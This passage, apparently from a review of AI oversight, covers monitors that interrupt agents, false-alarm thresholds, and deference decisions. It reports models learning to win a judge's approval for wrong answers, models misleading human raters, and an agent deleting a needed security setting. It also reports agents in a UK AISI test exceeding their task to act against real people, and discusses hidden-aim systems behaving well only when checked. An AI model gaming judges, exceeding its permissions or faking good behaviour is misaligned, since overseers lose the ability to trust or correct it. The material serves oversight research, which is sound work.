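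*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller overseer, which did badly. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether an agent would fail, and it separated failing runs from successful ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

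On questions that required facts from several articles, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 35–39%. Two other agents lost 0 to 7 points. Almost all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. A single interruption often made it drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

Better prediction would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. The second estimate is an upper limit, since no real selection rule always picks the better result, but it agrees with the earlier finding that choosing between finished answers is safer than revising one.

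In a household simulation, a warning raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The net-effect formula predicts a gain when so few runs would have succeeded without a warning.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that an alarm can also score well at predicting failure by recognising difficult tasks, and interrupting an agent doesn't make its task easier. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

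Mistaken objections can even lead an agent to spoil finished work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was correct but a later message blamed it for a problem. The agent had evidence supporting its work but couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. The agent recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections and found no replacement, but deleted it anyway.

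The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. Stronger models often damaged their work after finding the evidence that supported it. Mao and colleagues argue that the agent should keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. An overseer can make that easier by asking for evidence and telling the agent not to change anything in the meantime.

### Asking a stronger agent to reconsider

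Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested an overseer that was clearly weaker than the agent. A small model starts each task on a computer desktop and hands over to Claude Opus 5 if it seems likely to fail. After that, the small model watches. At every third step, it works out what it would do next, and the software examines its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The software compares these with activations from the small model's past runs:

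> doubt = (distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)²

A high score means the situation resembles the small model's failures more than its successes. If the score passes a threshold, the software discards Opus's pending action. It then uses a neutral message to ask Opus to reassess its progress and choose again, with more reasoning.

Wang and colleagues never show Opus the action that the small model would have taken, so that the weaker model can't steer the stronger one towards a particular choice. We have already seen models give up right answers when a message named a wrong one. The small model may still notice that a situation is difficult, even if it doesn't know what to do. Opus gets at most six such prompts per task, and they stop once two have changed its action.

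In the main test of 262 tasks, the small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 37% alone, and Opus alone solved 73% (191 tasks). Together they solved 178 tasks without the prompts and 193 with them, for less than a cent more per task.

The prompts can explain only part of that gain. The small model prompted Opus on 31 tasks, and the two models solved 20 of these, compared with 15 in the version without prompts. The other ten successes came from tasks where Opus never received a prompt, so they probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The gain of five on the prompted tasks could easily have the same cause. Even if it is real, it may come from the extra reasoning and not from the small model's choice of when to interrupt.

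Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of intervening. They could do so by replaying each prompted step with and without the prompt, and could test whether the timing mattered by giving Opus extra reasoning at random steps. LEASH is a sensible design for a weak overseer, but there is little evidence so far that its interventions help.

### Setting a threshold for the whole run

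One alarm is enough to interrupt a run, so the threshold should depend on the highest alarm score in each run and not on the average step. An overseer can record the highest score in each of many past successful runs, then choose a threshold that few of them exceed. *CURA* (2026) set limits on false alarms per run for computer-use agents in a similar way and tested them on runs not used to choose the threshold:

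| Limit on good runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% |

The limits held on average, but the overseer missed most failures at the two stricter settings.

Another method, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, adds up the evidence as the run goes on. The overseer starts with a score of 1. After each check, it multiplies the score by how much more likely that result is in a failing run than in a good one. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the false alarms, however many checks there are:

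> chance that a good run's score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For a 5% limit, the overseer intervenes when the score reaches 20. Suppose a check looks suspicious 30% of the time in failing runs and 10% of the time in good ones, independently of the other checks. Each suspicious result multiplies the score by 3, and each clean one by 7/9. Two suspicious results in a row bring the score to 9, and a third brings it to 27, so the overseer stops the agent. The overseer has to estimate these rates from past runs, and the limit is only as reliable as the estimates.

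Overman and Bayati adjust the threshold while the agent is working. They choose a target rate for harmful actions and update a level of caution after each action:

> new caution = old caution + step size × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action did damage and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.2, a harmful action raises caution by 0.19 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one. As caution rises, the overseer more often replaces the agent's choice with a safe fallback.

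They prove that the average harm approaches the target or falls below it, even if the kind of work changes. The rule can start out too lenient, so the average may exceed the target in a short run. In a text game of 100 steps, the rate was 6.2% with a target of 5%.

The method needs a fallback that is always safe and somebody who can tell whether each action did harm. It suits frequent, small losses, such as wrong refunds, but not very rare catastrophes, because it becomes more cautious only after the damage is done. It also doesn't limit unnecessary interruptions, so an overseer would have to count those separately.

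### A procedure for overseeing a running agent

These steps are not enough for an agent that hides its aims.

1. List the actions that the agent can't undo, and check before those. Let it read, search and edit recoverable files without interruption.
2. At each check, look for a reversible step that should come first, such as searching for another flight, making a backup or saving an email as a draft.
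3. If you have a doubt, pause the action or ask for confirmation. Replace the action only if you can check your replacement. After a pause, the agent's original action can still go ahead, but a wrong refund may be impossible to recover. Canale and Soulis allowed only replacements, so their results don't show how much safer a pause is. Pausing can also do harm halfway through a linked change, such as a transfer between two accounts, so pause before the first half.
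4. Tell the agent why you stopped it, and let it continue by another route. Send the case to a person after a fixed number of refusals.
5. Count every interruption as a cost. With 8 checks per run and a 2% false-alarm rate, 1,000 good runs produce 160 false alarms. If each takes six minutes to handle, that is 16 hours of work to set against the mistakes you prevent.
6. Before relying on the overseer, run 50 to 100 tasks with and without it, as Vasudev and colleagues advise. If you can restore the agent's surroundings, replay each intervention against the agent's own action. A pilot of this size may contain too few failures, or too few successes, to estimate both rates well. In the pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, the agent succeeded at only about one task in nine, so their estimate of how often interventions spoiled good runs rested on very few cases.

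## When a system's accuracy is not enough reason to defer

Like a tax adviser who earns a commission, an AI system could be right more often than its overseer but still pursue an aim the overseer would reject in a few important cases. If the overseer can't assume that every error is an honest mistake, the system's accuracy is only part of what the overseer should consider when deciding whether to defer.

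### Adding the system's aims to the rule

The rule for a single case weighed the gain from fixing an error against the loss from spoiling a right answer. It now needs two more quantities:

- q is the chance that this output serves an aim the overseer would reject.
- D is the damage that intervening would prevent if so.

With probability 1 − q the old rule still applies, and p is the chance of an honest mistake. The overseer should intervene when

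> q × D + (1 − q) × [p × G − (1 − p) × L] > c

Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a company's servers, and 99% of its updates are sound. Catching a bad one saves £1,000, holding up a good one costs £200, and each intervention takes £20 of somebody's time. If the agent makes only honest mistakes, intervening saves £10 on average and costs £218, so the overseer should leave the update alone. Now suppose the agent might have other aims and use the update to do £10 million of damage. Intervening is then worthwhile if the chance of that is more than about 1 in 48,000.

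By the same arithmetic, a weaker system can be a better choice than a stronger one. Suppose the company's own staff would get 95% of the updates right. Over 1,000 updates a year, the agent makes 10 mistakes and the staff make 50, so using the agent saves £40,000. But it also brings a 1% chance each year of a £10 million loss, which costs £100,000 on average, so the company does better with its less accurate staff.

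This rule is even easier to abuse than the old one, because nobody can measure q well. But D depends partly on what the system can do. AISI notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task, and limiting access is often easier than finding out a system's aims. If the agent can update only one server at a time, and staff can restore that server within the hour, the worst loss might be £5,000. The overseer should then leave the update alone unless it thinks the chance of bad intent is above 4%.

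### What a clean record can rule out

A long run of harmless updates is some evidence that the agent can be trusted. But the company would need about 144,000 harmless updates in a row, or 144 years' worth, to rule out with 95% confidence a 1 in 48,000 chance that any given update is harmful.

Deferring to an agent because of its accuracy record assumes that it acts the same way whether or not it expects a check. An agent with a hidden aim would have good reason to behave well on the cases people can check, and those cases make up its record. A good record in school mathematics is also weak evidence that its strategic advice is good when nobody can grade that advice.

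The record may be wrong even about accuracy, if it consists of a checker's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with a fallible checker, uses a simple identity:

> share correct = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers before training and 90% afterwards. If 10% of the accepted answers are wrong both times, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct rises from 54% to 81%. If the error rate among accepted answers instead grows from 10% to 50%, that share falls to 45%. The study shows that the same training record can fit either case, so only evidence from outside the checker can distinguish them.

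### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

A system that learns from a weak judge's approval learns whatever wins approval. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured against an answer key it never saw, barely changed and ended at only 20%.

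Judges that took no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel's 55% comes from the mildest of three runs, and the average was 65%. When Zhou instead trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers. Approval by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

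In a control, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key. The judge's approval then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by 3 points, so the harm came from rewarding approval. Training kept the wrong answers that the judge had missed, so the model did not need to intend to mislead. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, so an overseer watching for padding would not have noticed them.

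*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of such an error. A larger judge accepted a small model's fluent solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Choosing among drafts can have the same effect without any training. In another of Zhou's tests, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the judge picked its favourite. The judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points when it saw one program per problem and by 59 points when it saw all 16. The true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An overseer who asks for many versions of a report and keeps the most convincing one is doing a similar search.

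The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning on, the model got 84% right before the training, and the gap afterwards was only 9 points. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the gap could be at most 5 points. This is reassuring where somebody has measured accuracy independently, but an overseer who can't judge the content usually doesn't know how accurate the system is.

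Training against an imperfect judge can still improve a model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models learned to name the features behind a decision. One checker gave credit for every relevant feature and didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the model listed more irrelevant features. Its score from that checker reached 0.97 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.69. With an AI judge as the checker, the true score rose to 0.87, about as high as with an exact checker. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong checker also worked better than a weak one, but it still gave some credit that a panel of reference judges would have refused.

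Such errors are not getting easier to catch, since Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the team had expected.

### Human raters and persuasive errors

Researchers first raised this worry about people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. In one reading test, they accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained this way and 65% afterward, though the model had hardly become more accurate. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try.

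That result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't question that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Zhou's control is better evidence for that incentive, although it concerns AI judges.

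In a more direct experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned tactics. Starting with a better model, giving it guidance on strategy, and basing rewards partly on how it persuaded together made it both better behaved and more persuasive.

An overseer who knows little about a subject can't rely on right answers being more persuasive than wrong ones. Across the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models changed people's minds 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 78% when they argued for a wrong one. At those rates, finding an argument convincing should raise the odds that it is right by only about 4%. People who were confident and right were harder to mislead, but people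 with low confidence were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one.

### Whether to hand over more decisions

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that people will find it increasingly hard to avoid deferring, because those who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind those who don't, and because beyond some level of capability nobody could contain a hostile system. Greenblatt uses "deferring" more broadly than leaving an output alone. Under full deference, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy.

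Deference can also be partial. People might defer to a system on research but make strategic decisions themselves, or trust it fully on some tasks while treating it as a possible enemy on others. Greenblatt expects partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

Capability is only one of the conditions for deferring to a system. The system must also not be scheming, which means secretly working against people while appearing loyal. It must make a real effort on work that nobody can check, and show good judgement where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt would test for these conditions by observing behaviour, but only after ruling out systems that fake good behaviour or act differently because they recognise a test. The tests must then show that good conduct on checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. This last step is the hardest to establish, because a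 clean record on checkable work proves little about the rest.

Greenblatt recommends deferring first to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because they are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. An overseer who cared only about accuracy would instead pick the most capable system available. If the first systems are good enough, they can help make the next generation more trustworthy. If that first hand-over goes well and there is a small or moderate head start on outside dangers, Greenblatt personally estimates the chance that the systems then manage the risks at perhaps over 90%. Greenblatt also says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

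Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and generally to put this ahead of their other aims when they conflict. This request is in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train the models. Anthropic makes it because a model may be mistaken or have flawed values, perhaps without knowing it. A model with flawed values could sincerely believe that it should overrule people, so its own confidence can't decide the matter.

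The two positions are compatible. Greenblatt also wants systems to stay open to human correction, even after people have handed over most of the work. But a fallible person will sometimes stop a system that was right.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a system gains from letting a person stop it. A robot wants only what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

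> expected value if the person decides − the larger of 0 and the expected value of acting at once

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A person who never errs would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting is worth 7 on average, and the robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone.

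If the person is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10e. That beats acting at once only if e is below 30%, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A more accurate system has less reason to wait for a fallible person. A robot that was 95% sure would gain from waiting only if the person were wrong less than 5% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag used the same comparison to decide when a case should be passed on, but here the system makes the comparison itself.

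Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, the person errs less often when more is at stake, which makes waiting for the person's decision more attractive for important actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extended it to a version in which the person sends messages about their preferences.

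Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less sure of what people want. But a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies will choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. The game also assumes that the robot's only aim is the person's good. A system with another aim has no such reason to leave the switch alone, so an overseer who doubts the system's aims can't rely on the result.

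### What blind obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders. An obedient robot carries out each one. Another robot uses the orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever best serves that estimate. They measured the difference:

> autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's own choice − expected value of following the order

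If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of people is right, the best robot of the second kind does better than the obedient one. Its long-run advantage is larger when the person errs more, although it then learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. It has this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car's model includes journey time and fuel but not travel sickness. Its passenger keeps choosing a longer, straighter road, and the car treats these orders as mistakes. It could have an excellent record on time and fuel and still be making her ill. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more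 often than they needed to but still did better than the obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its method of estimating preferences can account for each one. If it often can't, the robot probably has the wrong model, so it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

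### Leaving an output alone and keeping the power to stop

If the robot that is 95% sure has to get approval for every action from a person who errs 10% of the time, each action is worth 8.5 on average, compared with 9 without approval. Now suppose that 1 action in 1,000 serves a hidden aim and would do 1,000 units of damage. Approval is worthwhile if the person would stop nine in ten of those harmful actions, because it would prevent an average loss of 0.9 per action while reducing the value of the other actions by about 0.5. If the harmful actions are so persuasive that the person would stop only one in ten, approval would prevent an average loss of just 0.1, which isn't enough to justify it.

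An overseer can avoid most of that loss by keeping the power to stop the system and seldom using it. An overseer who leaves one output alone can still decide differently about the next, but one who gives up the power to stop the system loses that choice in every later case, even if new evidence shows that trusting the system was a mistake.

| Leaving an output alone | Giving up the power to stop the system |
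|---|---|
| Accepting an agent's code without rewriting it | Letting the agent change the software that monitors it |
| Accepting a recommended drug dose | Removing the nurse's means of pausing the pump |
| Accepting its choice of supplier | Letting it sign contracts that nobody can cancel |

A system's accuracy can justify everything in the left-hand column, but it isn't enough to justify the right-hand column, because overseers keep the power to stop the system in case its track record is misleading.

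In 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, some AI agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests. The institute didn't need to be better at hacking than the agents to do this.

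### Checks that don't require judging the content

An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right still has three kinds of check worth paying for.

Limits on irreversible acts come first, because they work even if the overseer detects nothing. If an agent can pay out at most £5,000 a day and a person reviews the payments each evening, it can't lose more than £5,000 before somebody has a chance to notice. Software that the agent can't alter must enforce the limit. The limit should cover totals, since many small payments can add up to a large one, and any change to the agent's own permissions.

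Random audits can reveal a pattern. The overseer picks outputs in a way the system can't predict and sends them to a referee with more time or better information, as in a trial of disagreements, but includes outputs that nobody has questioned. If a share b of outputs is harmful and the referee recognises a share d of those, then

> chance of catching at least one in n audits = 1 − (1 − b × d)ⁿ

If 1 output in 100 is harmful and a referee recognises half of the harmful outputs, the referee has a 63% chance of catching at least one in 200 audits and a 95% chance in 600. Audits are poor protection against a single disaster, because if only 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, the same referee has a 1% chance of catching one in 200 audits. The audit results should also stay out of the system's training unless the referee is almost never wrong. Zhou's hidden check exposed the false approvals because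 the model had never learned to satisfy it.

A second system is useful if it works from the original question without seeing the first system's argument, but it must be able to solve the problem. When Zhou had judges commit to their own solution before choosing among the sixteen programs, the gap between approval and true success fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters but rose from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. The second system should also be trained differently from the first, because two systems trained to win the same judge's approval may miss the same errors the judge misses. Having the second system argue against the first is less dependable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced gaming of the judge, but still expects gaming unless the rules restrict the debaters.
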